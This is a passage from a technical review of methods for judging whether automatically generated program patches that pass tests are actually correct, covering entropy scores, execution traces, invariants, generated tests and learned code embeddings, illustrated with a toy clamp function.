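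The larger experiment covered 197 Defects4J bugs and 1,290 plausible patches from older repair tools, with one correct patch per bug. Entropy-delta ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for Shibboleth, an assessor that combines code similarity with test coverage. Yang and colleagues also used the score to decide which untested patches to run first, which saved an average of 24 test runs per bug, but a median of only five. An error in this ordering wastes time but does not let a wrong patch through.

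A second experiment treated every patch with a positive entropy-delta as correct. Yang and colleagues reported a precision of 90%, compared with 76% for Panther, a classifier that combines learned embeddings with hand-designed features. The two figures don't seem to describe the same mix of patches. An assessor's precision and its two recall rates determine what share of the patches were correct, which comes to about 82% for entropy-delta and 56% for Panther. After adjusting for this difference, Panther looks better. It raises the odds that a patch it accepts is correct by a factor of 2.5, compared with 2.0 for entropy-delta. If one patch in ten were correct, precision would be about 22% for Panther and 18% for entropy-delta.

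The ranking result has a different weakness, which is that the models were trained on public code that may have included the developers' fixes for Defects4J bugs. Yang and colleagues argue that the risk is lower because machine-generated patches are not available online. But many correct patches are identical to the developers' fix, and a model that had memorised the fix would assign those patches a high probability.

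*Attention* tested entropy with another model and found that entropy ranked patches better than any of the three similarity scores. On the 902 patches, the first correct patch came at position 1.9 on average. On PraPR's patches, it came at 4.1 with sum entropy and 4.7 with mean entropy, both only slightly better than the 5.3 that bounds a random order.

### Correct fixes that look wrong, and wrong ones that look right

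Each method in this section assumes that correct patches are small, similar to existing code, or natural. But developers' fixes often aren't small. Their average S3 distance in *Attention* was 41, compared with 16 for overfitting patches from PraPR and 26 for those from the older tools. Some bugs need a new branch or a change in several files, and a repair tool that can make only small edits will produce small wrong patches for them. Of the 18 projects with only developer fixes to test, ODS did worst on Closure, where many fixes change more than ten lines.

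Correct patches can also look quite unlike the developers' fix. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, some correct patches changed a different part of the program than the developers did. A developer could repair clamp by replacing its whole body with `return max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which is correct but a much larger edit than adding a check that returns 10.

Naturalness fails when the requirement is unusual. If `clamp` belonged to a project whose integer ranges exclude their upper end, the correct patch would return `hi - 1`, and `return hi` would be wrong. A language model trained on thousands of ordinary clamp functions might well score the wrong patch higher. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that, because the model in their own method scores code one token at a time, it may rate several readable lines with a subtle error above one correct line that is hard to follow.

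This matters more when a language model also writes the patches. GenProg could paste in a statement that made no sense in its new location, and a naturalness score could catch that. A language model tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability, so even its wrong patches usually read well. In the extreme case, where the same model writes and scores the patches under the same conditions, sum entropy ranks them by how likely the model was to write them. That ranking may still be useful, since picking the most frequently generated patch beat a learned selector in one of Nafis's comparisons. But it isn't an independent check, because a wrong patch to which the model assigns high probability will tend to be generated often and also score well.

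The early studies contain little direct evidence on this point and mostly used patches from older tools, but one result from the ODS experiments is consistent with it. When the team trained ODS on patches from 18 tools and tested it on the remaining one, it caught 81% of overfitting patches on average. It caught only 18 of 56 from SequenceR, a neural network that learned to write patches from examples. Learned generation can't be the whole explanation, because ODS also missed most of the overfitting patches from SimFix, which doesn't use a neural network.

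## Evidence from program behaviour: execution traces and invariants

A wrong patch can read naturally and still change how the program runs. Dynamic assessors look for such changes by running the buggy and patched programs on the same inputs. They record either the sequence of statements executed, called a trace, or the values of variables during the run.

Execution traces can expose a wrong patch that passes the tests, as with jKali's patch for the Defects4J bug Chart-15. A method that draws a chart threw an exception when the chart had no data. jKali, a Java version of the repair tool Kali, inserted `if (true) return;` at the start of the method. The patched method draws nothing, so it never throws the exception, and the tests check only for that exception. But a passing test that used to run the drawing code now skips all of it, so its trace changes drastically.

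### PATCH-SIM and TEST-SIM

*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* builds an assessor on two assumptions. PATCH-SIM is the assumption that a correct patch changes passing runs little and failing runs more. TEST-SIM is the assumption that two inputs with similar traces probably have the same result, so a new input that runs like a failing test probably fails too. Later papers call the whole assessor PATCH-SIM. It works in four steps:

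1. A random test generator called Randoop runs on the buggy program for three minutes. The assessor keeps the generated tests that reach the patched method and picks up to 20 of them at random.
2. It runs each new test on the buggy program and labels it passing or failing, whichever the known test with the closest trace is. This step compares only what happens inside calls to the patched method. If a passing and a failing test are equally close, it discards the new test.
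3. It runs all the tests, old and new, before and after the patch, and measures how much each trace changes.
4. It rejects the patch if a passing test changes too much, or if the failing tests don't change more than the passing ones.

The distance between two traces a and b is

distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|),

where LCS(a, b) is their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that can be made from either trace by deleting statements. Identical traces have distance 0, and traces with no statement in common have distance 1. Let A_p be the largest distance for any passing test and A_f the average distance for the failing tests. The assessor rejects the patch if A_p ≥ 0.25 or A_p ≥ A_f. It uses the largest distance for passing tests because a wrong patch may disturb only a few of them, and the average for failing tests because a real fix should change them all. If there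 are no passing tests at all, it accepts the patch.

The generated inputs help with bugs like Lang-39, where a loop crashes on lists that contain an empty element. The correct fix skips those elements. The repair tool Nopol instead skipped the whole loop whenever the parameter `repeat` was false. In the project's tests, `repeat` is true in every passing test and false in every failing one, so the patch doesn't change how the passing tests run. A new input with `repeat` false and no empty elements would finish the loop in the buggy program, as the passing tests do, so step 2 would label it passing. The patched program would skip the loop on this input, and this large change would count against the patch.

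Neither assumption helps with `clamp`, because the two patches run the same statements in the same order on every input and differ only in the value that the new statement returns.

| Call | Result before the patch | Statements run before | Statements run after either patch | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clamp(5, 0, 10) | Pass | check lo, return x | check lo, check hi, return x | 0.33 |
| clamp(-3, 0, 10) | Pass | check lo, return lo | check lo, return lo | 0 |
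| clamp(15, 0, 10) | Fail | check lo, return x | check lo, check hi, new return | 0.67 |

If the traces contained only these statements, A_p would be 0.33, and the assessor would reject both patches, including the correct one. But in step 3 it compares the trace of the whole test. If each test also ran 20 unrelated statements, the distances would shrink to about 0.04 for the first call and 0.09 for the third, and the assessor would accept both patches. New inputs don't change these results. In the buggy program, clamp(150, 0, 100) takes the same path as the passing test clamp(5, 0, 10) and the failing test clamp(15, 0, 10), so step 2 discards it.

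### What the trace comparison caught

The researchers tested the assessor on 139 patches that five repair tools produced for Defects4J bugs. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches and kept all 29 correct ones, which raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%. The set contains no patches for the Defects4J projects Closure and Mockito because Randoop could not generate any tests for them.

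A sample of 29 correct patches is too small to show that false rejections are rare. If the true rate were 10%, about one sample in twenty of this size would contain no false rejections. *Invalidator* also reports that the 0.25 threshold was tuned on the patches used for the evaluation. Its figures suggest that this had little effect, since any threshold from 0.15 upwards accepted all the correct patches, while 0.1 rejected one and 0.05 rejected four.

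In a larger test on 194 developer fixes, the assessor wrongly rejected 16, or 8%. All 16 had changed the program's control flow substantially. In six cases, the passing tests behaved differently after the fix. In the other ten, they behaved almost the same but executed different statements, for example because the developer had called another method that does the same job. This is the opposite of `clamp`, where the paths match but the results differ.

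Most of the benefit came from rerunning the project's existing tests. Without any generated inputs, the assessor still rejected 54 incorrect patches and no correct ones. The contrast between passing and failing tests was more important than the generated inputs. Ignoring that contrast and ranking patches by the average change across the original tests that reach the patched code would have rejected 43% of the correct patches along with 56% of the incorrect ones. Ranking by edit size would have rejected 67% of the correct patches for the same share of incorrect ones.

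For 21 of the incorrect patches that the assessor accepted, the only test covering the patched method was a failing one, which left few or no passing runs to compare. For 27, some of which overlap with these 21, Randoop did not reach the method or did not find an input that exposed the error. This suggests that the assessor will do worst on poorly tested code, where overfitting is probably also most common.

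Traces and static rules catch different mistakes. Anti-patterns, the list of forbidden edits, rejected 27 of the 110 incorrect patches and one correct one. PATCH-SIM had accepted 14 of those 27, so using both would have caught 76 incorrect patches while rejecting one correct patch.

*Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) called the two heuristics promising but criticised the choice of patches used to test them and asked for larger experiments. *Attention* later reported that dynamic assessors broadly kept their effectiveness on PraPR's patches but performed substantially worse on patches with more complicated changes. This is consistent with the results on developer fixes, where every false rejection involved a substantial change in control flow.

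### Likely invariants

The overfitting `clamp` patch gets a value wrong, so an assessor that records values might be more likely to find the error. A program invariant is a property that holds every time the program reaches a certain point. For instance, at the end of a correct `clamp`, the result is never greater than `hi`, as long as the caller gives the bounds in the right order. True invariants are hard to establish for real projects, so researchers usually work with likely invariants, properties that held in every observed run.

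The best-known tool for finding invariants is Daikon. It runs the program on its tests and records the values of variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each method. It then compares the values with a list of templates, such as "this variable is constant" or "this variable is never greater than that one", and reports those that fit. Daikon has 311 templates, according to *Invalidator*. It also applies a confidence threshold, but *ClassInvGen* (2025) warns that the invariants that pass it are not always correct, even for the tests that Daikon learned from.

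In the three `clamp` tests, `lo` is always 0 and `hi` is always 10. For the correct patch, Daikon could find these properties, among others:

- `hi` equals 10;
- the result is never greater than `hi`;
- the result is never greater than 10.

The second is the intended behaviour of `clamp`, and the others hold only because of the tests chosen. The overfitting patch returns the same results, 5, 0 and 10, on the same inputs, so Daikon reports identical invariants for both patches. With only three runs, its confidence threshold might remove some of them, but it would remove the same ones in both cases, so no comparison of the invariants can tell the patches apart.

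Running clamp(150, 0, 100) as well would make the two sets differ. "Never greater than 10" would still hold for the overfitting patch but not for the correct one, which returns 100. But Daikon cannot determine which set is right. The intended property, "never greater than `hi`", would still hold for both patches, because 10 is less than 100. The overfitting patch violates it only when `hi` is below 10, as in clamp(7, 0, 5).

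*ClassInvGen* identifies a key weakness of Daikon, which is that it cannot distinguish properties that always hold from those that hold only in particular tests. More tests help, and *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) cites research that found a strong correlation between the size of a test suite and the validity of the invariants learned from it. People also make mistakes when they sort the invariants themselves. In another experiment cited in the 2019 paper, programmers misjudged between 9% and 32% of the correct invariants and between 26% and 59% of the incorrect ones.

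Invariants can be learned from the buggy program even when the bug is new. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) uses them to vary a repair tool's search. The tool records which invariants each candidate patch violates and favours candidates that violate different invariants from the rest. This can produce patches that behave differently from each other, but it does not identify the correct one.

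### Using the developers' fix to sort the invariants

In research datasets, the reference patch can serve as the standard for correct behaviour. The simplest method runs Daikon on the program with the reference patch applied and rejects any patch that violates one of the inferred invariants. Evaluations usually call this method GT-Invariant, for "ground truth".

A study tested the invariant method on QuixBugs, a benchmark of 40 small programs that implement classic algorithms, such as sorting and searching, each with a bug on a single line. In *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) added usable Java tests and a correct Java version of every program. For the later journal version, they collected 338 plausible patches and manually judged 53.3% of them to be overfitting. The invariant method agreed with the manual verdict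 on 58.3% of the patches, compared with 53.3% for rejecting every patch.

Two methods that used the reference programs to generate tests reached 98.2% and 80.8%, so a lack of reference programs doesn't explain the weak result. *Invalidator* attributes the false alarms of such invariant methods partly to developers who add unrelated code along with a fix, which creates extra invariants that a correct patch need not satisfy. That seems less likely for QuixBugs, where each bug takes up one line. Accidental invariants, like those in the `clamp` example, may be a better explanation.

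### Invalidator's two rules

The assessor Invalidator tries to discard irrelevant invariants by comparing three programs: the buggy one (B), the reference (G) and the patched one (P). It runs Daikon on each, separately for passing and failing tests, and constructs two sets:

- C, the "correct specification", contains the invariants that both B and G satisfy on passing tests. These describe behaviour that the developers' fix left alone.
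- E, the "error specification", contains the invariants that B satisfies on failing tests and G does not. These describe the bug.

It rejects the patch if any member of C is missing from P's invariants on passing tests, or if any member of E remains in P's invariants on failing tests. Neither rule uses invariants that appear only in G, such as those from unrelated new code.

The first rule catches a patch for Math-84, a bug that could make an optimisation method loop forever. The developers made the loop stop once the results had converged, while the repair tool Kali made it stop after one pass. For both the buggy program (B) and the developers' version (G), Daikon inferred that an iteration counter increased when the method ran. For Kali's version, it inferred that the counter increased by exactly one. Invalidator treats the original invariant as missing and rejects the patch.

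The verdict is right, but the reasoning is weak, because a counter that has gone up by one is still higher than before. Invalidator uses a logic solver to check whether two invariants are equivalent, so it treats a ≥ b and b ≤ a as the same, but it does not check whether one invariant implies the other. A correct patch could therefore break the first rule by making a stronger property true.

The second rule catches a Nopol patch for Math-58, where fitting a curve to certain data caused an exception. The developers sent the data through another method that handles the exception, while Nopol added a condition that prevents the program from reaching it. The invariant that exposes the patch is the class of an object that one method passes to another. That class is the same in B and P but different in G, so part of the "error" remains. RGT, which generates tests from the reference program, missed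 this patch. But the invariant reflects how the developers organised their fix, so a correct patch that handled the exception elsewhere and left the object alone would also break the rule. Wu and colleagues offer a better approach for such cases, which is to treat a difference from the reference as something to inspect further.

If neither rule rejects the patch, or if Daikon doesn't finish within five hours, Invalidator falls back on a classifier based on the source code. It uses CodeBERT, a language model trained on source code, to turn each of the three programs into a list of 768 numbers. It then compares the patched program's list with the other two, using subtraction, multiplication, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. A logistic regression trained on labelled patches converts the results into a probability that the patch overfits, and Invalidator rejects the patch if that probability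 exceeds 0.975.

On `clamp`, the two rules would accept both patches, because the patches' invariants are identical on all three tests and match the reference's. Only the classifier could separate them, using the fact that the constant 10 does not appear in the developers' fix.

### Invalidator's results and its need for the reference patch

*Invalidator* reports results on 139 patches. Its abstract mentions 885, but most of those were used for training and validation. The 139 are nearly the same set that PATCH-SIM's developers used, with one label changed from incorrect to correct. The table gives the main results, with the improvement in odds in the last column.

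| Assessor | Uses the reference patch | Overfitting patches rejected (of 109) | Correct patches accepted (of 30) | Improvement in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH-SIM | No | 62 | 30 | 2.3 |
| GT-Invariant | Yes | 59 | 23 | 1.7 |
| RGT | Yes | 70 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Invalidator, two rules only | Yes | 56 | 28 | 1.9 |
| Invalidator, classifier only | Yes | 74 | 27 | 2.8 |
| Invalidator, complete | Yes | 86 | 27 | 4.3 |

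The complete version of Invalidator has the best figures. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for overfitting patches, is 0.87. Since 78% of the patches overfit, an assessor that rejected every patch would score 0.88, so F1 understates how well the tool separates the two kinds of patch. Its recall rates of 79% for overfitting patches and 90% for correct ones are more informative, although the second is based on only 30 patches.

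The text classifier contributed more to the result than the invariants did. It caught 74 overfitting patches on its own, and adding the two rules caught another 12 without rejecting any additional correct patches. The rules caught 51% of overfitting patches when they used invariants from every method that the tests ran, but only 35% when they used invariants from just the methods that the developers had changed.

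Invalidator needs a reference patch because both of its rules require the invariants of the reference program and its classifier measures the distance from the reference code. In the original paper, the researchers state that they assume a reference patch is available and that this limits the tool's use in ordinary program repair. A 2026 comparison mistakenly groups Invalidator with the tools that do not need a reference patch and so could work on new bugs.

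Without the reference, the classifier caught only 36 of the 109 overfitting patches and accepted 28 of the 30 correct ones. Acceptance therefore raises the odds that a patch is correct by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.8 when the classifier has the reference and 2.3 for PATCH-SIM, which never uses one.

The Invalidator paper suggests two uses for the tool besides evaluating repair tools. It could help train models to write repairs, where the developers' fixes for the training bugs are already known. It could also be used for regressions, which are bugs that a recent change introduced into working code. The version from before that change could then serve as the reference.

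## Evidence from newly generated tests

None of the project's tests distinguishes the two `clamp` patches, but the call `clamp(7, 0, 5)` does. The correct patch returns 5 and the overfitting one returns 10. Assessors that generate tests search for calls like this. When an assessor finds one, the developer gets a failing case to run and check, which a classifier's score or a trace distance doesn't provide.

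### Generating inputs and finding the right answers

Most of the Java studies below use EvoSuite or Randoop. Both tools write unit tests, short programs that create objects, call methods and check the results. Randoop strings method calls together at random. EvoSuite starts with random tests, then evolves them with a genetic algorithm that favours tests reaching more branches of the code. Ye and colleagues ran each tool 3,510 times on Defects4J projects. EvoSuite produced no tests in 31 runs, compared with 1,080 for Randoop. EvoSuite's tests also covered more of the code.

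Neither tool solves the oracle problem. Each can only run a generated call, record what the program returns and write that value into the test as an assertion. The test passes on that program and fails on any program that returns a different value. Whether such a failure reveals a mistake depends on which program the recorded value came from, as the call clamp(7, 0, 5) shows.

| Program that supplied the answer | Asserted result | Correct patch | Overfitting patch |
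|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fix | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Buggy program | 7 | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting patch | 10 | Fails | Passes |

The input is the same in every row, but only the developers' fix leads to the right verdict on both patches.

### DiffTGen: searching where the patch matters

Random inputs often miss the behaviour that a patch changes. If a patch replaces the condition x < 999 with x < 1000, the two versions behave differently only when x is 999. Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, built a tool called DiffTGen that directs the search towards such inputs. It works in three steps:

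1. It adds a dummy statement to the patched program, placed so that it runs only when the buggy and patched versions would execute differently. EvoSuite then searches for inputs that reach this statement.
2. It runs both versions on each input and compares the values they return, the exceptions they throw and the objects they modify.
3. If the results differ, it runs the developers' version to find out which is right. If the patched program is wrong, DiffTGen reports the patch as overfitting and writes a test that asserts the right value.

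For the overfitting `clamp` patch, the dummy statement would run only when `x` exceeds `hi`, and EvoSuite might reach it with `clamp(7, 0, 5)`. For that call, the buggy program returns 7, the patched program returns 10, and the developers' version returns 5, so the patch is wrong. The call `clamp(12, 0, 10)` would also reach the statement but would not reveal the error, because 10 is the correct result.

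Lang-51 is a real bug in a method that converts text to true or false. The method crashed on the input "tru". Nopol's patch stopped the crash by weakening a check on the first letter, so the method returned true for any three-character string ending in "es". In under four minutes, DiffTGen found the input "@es", for which the patched method returns true instead of false.

Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. It reached the changed code in 72 of them, found a difference in output for 61 and showed that 39 were wrong. They report a detection rate of 49% (39 of 79) because they had judged the other ten patches to be correct. But they only presumed that the 79 were wrong, so DiffTGen caught more than 49% of the overfitting patches if some of the 79 are correct. Restarting the search also helped, as thirty one-minute searches exposed 39 patches and a single 30-minute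 search exposed 27.

### Random testing with ground truth

RGT is simpler. It rejects a patch that fails any test generated from the developers' version. Ye and colleagues first ran every test three times on the developers' version and discarded the about 2% that failed, since those tests give unstable results. They then ran the remaining 4.5 million tests on their 638 patches.

RGT flagged 274 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting, or 72%, compared with 143 for DiffTGen. The paper calls this a 190% improvement, but 274 is 1.9 times 143, an improvement of about 92%. EvoSuite's tests caught 248 of the 274 patches. Randoop generated about twenty times as many tests, but they caught only 26 patches that EvoSuite's missed.

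RGT leads partly because DiffTGen can compare only values it has recorded. DiffTGen missed 16 patches for the bug Chart-1 because the changed lines produced no value to record. RGT also counts a missing or unexpected exception as a difference. In 32% of EvoSuite's test failures, the developers' version threw an exception and the patched program did not. But the two methods also differed in search time and in how they observed the programs, and Wu and colleagues caution that the experiment can't show that any one of these factors caused the gap.

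Detection also depended on code coverage. Test suites that exposed a wrong patch covered 84% of the relevant code on average, while those that exposed nothing covered 51%. The Closure project was the hardest, because its methods need complicated data structures as input and many of the methods are private. RGT caught 9 of the 37 overfitting patches there, and DiffTGen caught none.

Ye and colleagues could compare RGT with PATCH-SIM, the trace-based assessor, on only 20 overfitting patches. RGT detected 18 and PATCH-SIM detected 10, including the two that RGT missed. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that traces can reveal errors that generated tests miss.

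### Disagreements with the labels

RGT also flagged 16 of the 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Ye and colleagues examined each case and concluded that ten were overfitting. They sent the failing tests to the researchers who had assigned the labels, and those researchers agreed in all ten cases.

Two of the ten patches came from the repair tool CapGen, which had produced three patches for the bug Lang-43. All three insert the statement `next(pos)`. One puts it inside an `if` block, as the developers did, while the other two put it one and two lines earlier, outside the block. On ten of the generated tests, the misplaced statement made the program run out of memory, which a reviewer would be unlikely to predict from reading the code alone.

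The other six patches were correct, so RGT's verdicts were false alarms:

- **Math-73 (one patch).** A test set an accuracy threshold to about −1397. The program compares this threshold with absolute values, so a negative one makes no sense, but the generator had no way to infer that.
- **Lang-7 (two patches).** The patched programs threw the right exception, but from a different method.
- **Math-93 (one patch).** The developers' version looked up a stored value that the patched program calculated, and the two results differed in the seventeenth digit.
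- **Chart-5 (one patch).** On an illegal input, the patched program crashed, while the developers' version returned before reaching the code that fails.
- **Math-86 (one patch).** The patched program reported an invalid value that the developers' version silently ignored, so the patch was arguably better than the reference.

Ye and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 6 in 257, or 2.3%. But 160 of those patches were copies of the developers' fix, so they were very unlikely to fail tests that the fix passes. Of the other 97, ten were mislabeled, and a manual check found two more overfitting patches that no test had caught. That leaves 85 correct patches written differently from the fix, and RGT rejected six of them, or 7%.

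The higher figure is more informative because an exact copy of the developer's fix can be recognised without an assessor. It also weakens one of the paper's arguments for RGT over PATCH-SIM, which had wrongly rejected 8% of developer fixes in a separate experiment. Among patches that differ in wording from the fix, acceptance by RGT raises the odds of correctness by a factor of about 3.3. Missed overfitting patches limit this figure more than false alarms do.

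RGT took about 14 minutes per patch with EvoSuite, nearly 90% of it spent generating tests. Because the tests come from the developers' version, they can be reused for every patch to the same bug. Tests from earlier studies caught 219 of the 381 overfitting patches and took about 2.4 minutes per patch. More recent audits use similar comparisons with the developers' fix to check coding agents' patches that have passed a benchmark.

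### Opad: crashes and memory errors

Without a reference patch, an assessor can still check rules that every program should obey, such as not crashing or misusing memory. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, applied this idea to C programs with a tool called Opad. Opad gets its inputs from AFL, which repeatedly mutates the input files of existing tests and keeps the mutants that reach new paths through the code. This produced between 452 and 31,904 new tests per bug. Valgrind checks the runs for memory errors, such as leaks or the use of values that were never set.

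Large C programs usually contain other bugs, so even a correctly patched program may crash on some of these inputs. Opad therefore rejects a patch if the patched program fails any test that the buggy program passes, but ignores tests that both versions fail. If it counted those tests too, it would reject correct patches for 53% of the bugs studied.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, or 75%. However, 248 of the 427 were patches for a single bug in the image library libtiff, and Opad rejected all of them. For the remaining bugs, it rejected 73 of 179 patches, or 41%.

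It also rejected three correct patches. One was for the same libtiff bug, where the buggy program stopped before reaching an outdated assertion. The correct patch let the program continue, and the assertion failed. The patch had only uncovered this real failure, which the libtiff developers fixed after Yang and colleagues reported it.

Both `clamp` patches would pass Opad, because it checks only for crashes and memory errors and neither patch causes any. Yang and colleagues estimate that, with a better oracle, up to 40% of the generated tests for some bugs could help reject more wrong patches.

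### Poracle and FixCheck: answers from users and language models

Some methods ask a person for the correct outputs of the generated tests. DiffTGen could in principle do this on a new bug by showing a developer the two outputs and asking which, if either, is right. This would be easy for clamp(7, 0, 5), where the developer would reject both 7 and 10, but could be hard for a large data structure. Xin and Reiss left this version to future work.

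In *Poracle*, Ismayilzada, Rahman and colleagues ask the user for a general rule instead of individual answers. The user extends an existing test with a preservation condition, which states when the program should behave the same before and after the patch. Poracle then searches for an input that meets the condition but gives different results in the two versions.

For `clamp`, a suitable preservation condition is that x is at most `hi`, because the buggy program is right in all those cases. This would catch the regression in the patch `if x > 10: return 10`, but not the original overfitting patch, which changes results only when x exceeds `hi`. A preservation condition can expose regressions, but it doesn't specify the correct behaviour where the old behaviour was wrong.

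*A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) describes FixCheck as combining random testing with language models to generate fault-revealing tests. FixCheck varies the inputs of existing tests and has a language model write the assertions. Starting from `clamp(15, 0, 10)`, it might produce `clamp(7, 0, 5)`. If the model associates `clamp` with its usual meaning, it would probably assert that the result is 5. The overfitting patch would then fail the test, without a reference patch or any help from the user.

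The assertion is still a guess about what the developers wanted. If a project's ranges exclude their upper end, the right answer is 4, and the model's test would reject the correct patch. Wu and colleagues also point out that a generated test can be based on the same misunderstanding as the faulty patch. This is a particular risk when one model writes both, as can happen when a coding agent refines its patch against tests it generated.

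### Using generated tests to guide the repair

A test that exposes one bad patch might also lead a repair tool to a better one. Once the patches have been generated, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass. But if the tool searches again with the larger test suite, the tests also affect which patches it finds and how many it has time to try. Wu and colleagues therefore treat filtering finished patches and adding tests during the search as separate questions.

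SPR, a repair tool for C, normally stops at the first patch that passes the existing tests. Its search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the bugs studied, but the first passing patch was correct for only 11 of them. Yang and colleagues made SPR continue whenever Opad, which checks patches with newly generated tests, rejected a patch. They report that SPR then repaired 12 bugs correctly. The additional repair was for a libtiff bug where 13 overfitting patches came before the correct one.

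The total of 12 holds only when Opad checks just for crashes. According to the paper's bug-by-bug results, SPR with all of Opad's checks repaired ten bugs correctly, one fewer than without Opad, even though Opad rejected 265 of SPR's 290 overfitting patches. SPR gained the libtiff repair but lost two in PHP because the memory checks rejected the correct patches.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* reports a similar experiment with Nopol, a repair tool that builds a patch by converting tests into logical constraints and solving them. The method, UnsatGuided, uses EvoSuite to generate more tests from the buggy program and adds them as constraints. Some of these tests assert the buggy behaviour, so UnsatGuided discards any that contradict the project's own tests.

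To evaluate the new patches, the researchers used a separate set of tests with expected outputs from the developers' version. A patch had introduced a regression if it failed a test that the buggy program passed, and was an incomplete fix if it failed a test that the buggy program also failed. Wu and colleagues report that regressions decreased in 16 of the 19 relevant cases, while incomplete fixing improved in two cases and got worse in two.

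The `clamp` example shows why UnsatGuided helps prevent regressions but doesn't help with incomplete fixes. From the buggy program, EvoSuite might generate a test asserting that clamp(50, 0, 100) returns 50, which is correct and guards against a regression. It might also generate a test asserting that clamp(7, 0, 5) returns 7, which is the bug itself. The second test doesn't contradict the three project tests, because the wrong patch `if x > 10: return 10` passes all four. UnsatGuided would therefore keep the second test, and the correct patch would fail it.

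A formal contract avoids this problem because it states the required result without referring to any version of the program. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) checked patches against contracts using Pex, a test generator that explores a program's paths up to a fixed limit and looks for inputs that violate the contract. For `clamp`, the contract would require the result to equal `hi` whenever `x` exceeds `hi`. On the overfitting patch, Pex would look for an input where `x` exceeds `hi` and `hi` is not 10, such as `clamp(7, 0, 5)`.

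Zemín and colleagues ran four repair tools on small student programs, using test suites of different sizes, and judged the results against the contracts. Larger suites reduced some overfitting, but they could also reduce the number of correct fixes. The tools had limited resources, and every extra test takes time that a tool could otherwise spend trying another patch.

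## Evidence from trained representations of code changes

ODS, the static classifier, uses 202 patch features that its developers chose in advance. Since 2020, several groups have instead trained neural networks to learn the relevant properties from the code itself. Like ODS, these assessors run no tests and need no reference patch for the bug at hand, but they need a large collection of labelled patches for training.

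The network turns a piece of code into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers also called a vector. Training adjusts the network so that similar pieces of code get similar vectors. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a human reader. The assessors usually work in four steps:

1. They extract two fragments from the patch. One contains the removed lines and the other the added lines, and both include the unchanged lines nearby.
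2. A network called an encoder turns the fragments into two vectors, b for the buggy code and p for the patched code.
3. A fixed formula combines b and p into one vector that describes the change.
4. A classifier, trained on labelled patches, turns that vector into a probability that the patch is correct.

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per fragment, and gives b = (0.6, 0.8) for the buggy `clamp` and p = (0.8, 0.6) for the correct patch. The difference p − b is (0.2, −0.2), and multiplying the vectors element by element gives (0.48, 0.48). Their cosine similarity is 0.96 and the distance between them is 0.28. The classifier could receive all six numbers. The overfitting patch differs from the correct one by a single token, `10` instead of `hi`, so its vector might be (0.79, 0.61). The classifier can separate the two patches only if the encoder's vector changes with that token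 and the training data links the change to correctness.

### Ready-made embeddings

In *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness*, Tian and colleagues compared several existing encoders, including BERT, a language model already trained on Wikipedia; CC2Vec, a network designed for code changes; and Doc2Vec, which they trained on 36,364 developer patches.

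They began without a classifier, accepting a patch if its vector was close enough to that of the buggy code. They set the threshold so that three quarters of developer fixes would pass, then tried it on 62,825 machine-generated patches. With Doc2Vec, it accepted 89% of the correct patches and 59% of the overfitting ones, so acceptance raised the odds that a patch was correct by a factor of only 1.5. With BERT, it accepted 6% of the correct patches and 21% of the overfitting ones, so an accepted patch was less likely to be correct than a rejected one. BERT gives short fragments nearly identical vectors. Half of the developer fixes had a cosine similarity to the buggy code above 0.997, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate correct patches from overfitting ones.

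The labels in this experiment were also rough. Tian and colleagues counted a patch as incorrect if it changed a different file or location from the developers' fix, so any correct patch that fixed the bug elsewhere was mislabelled. They labelled 59,875 of the 64,293 patches in the full pool this way and judged the remaining 4,418 by hand.

A trained classifier did better because it can give some of the numbers in a vector more weight than others. On 1,000 patches, BERT with logistic regression classified 74.4% correctly. Its AUC was 0.81, which is the probability that it scores a random correct patch above a random overfitting one (0.5 is chance). CC2Vec was almost as good, at 73.9% and 0.79. The classifier mattered more than the choice between these two encoders, since BERT with a decision tree reached only 63.6%.

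Tian and colleagues also tested BERT with logistic regression on the 139 patches from the PATCH-SIM study. They report that it could reject 43 of the 109 overfitting patches without rejecting any of the 30 correct ones, compared with 62 for PATCH-SIM. But they found the threshold for this result by looking at the test patches. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejected 85 overfitting patches and 14 correct ones.

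### Failing tests, bug reports and surrounding code

Tian's group later built BATS, which uses the test that exposes the bug as well as the changed lines. It looks for earlier bugs with similar failing tests and checks whether the new patch resembles their fixes. For `clamp`, the closest match might be a function that caps percentages at 100. A constant is correct there, so the comparison could favour the wrong patch.

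*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes Quatrain as treating patch assessment as question answering. The bug report is the question, and the assessor estimates whether the patch answers it. A report that `clamp` "ignores the upper bound" would be useful evidence against a patch that returns 10, because it includes a requirement that the tests do not. The method works only if someone has written such a report.

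Cache (2022) parses the changed code and related unchanged code into syntax trees and encodes paths through those trees. In `clamp`, the unchanged code would include the existing check for `lo`, which a naturalness score can also use. On a set of 1,183 patches, Cache classified 75.4% correctly, compared with 66.8% for the best combination of a ready-made embedding and a simple classifier.

### APPT: training the encoder too

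Systems that use ready-made embeddings train only the classifier. APPT also adjusts the encoder on labelled patches, a step called fine-tuning. It joins the BERT vectors for the buggy and patched code, passes them through a network designed for sequences, and trains all the parts together. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so APPT cuts off the end of any longer fragment.

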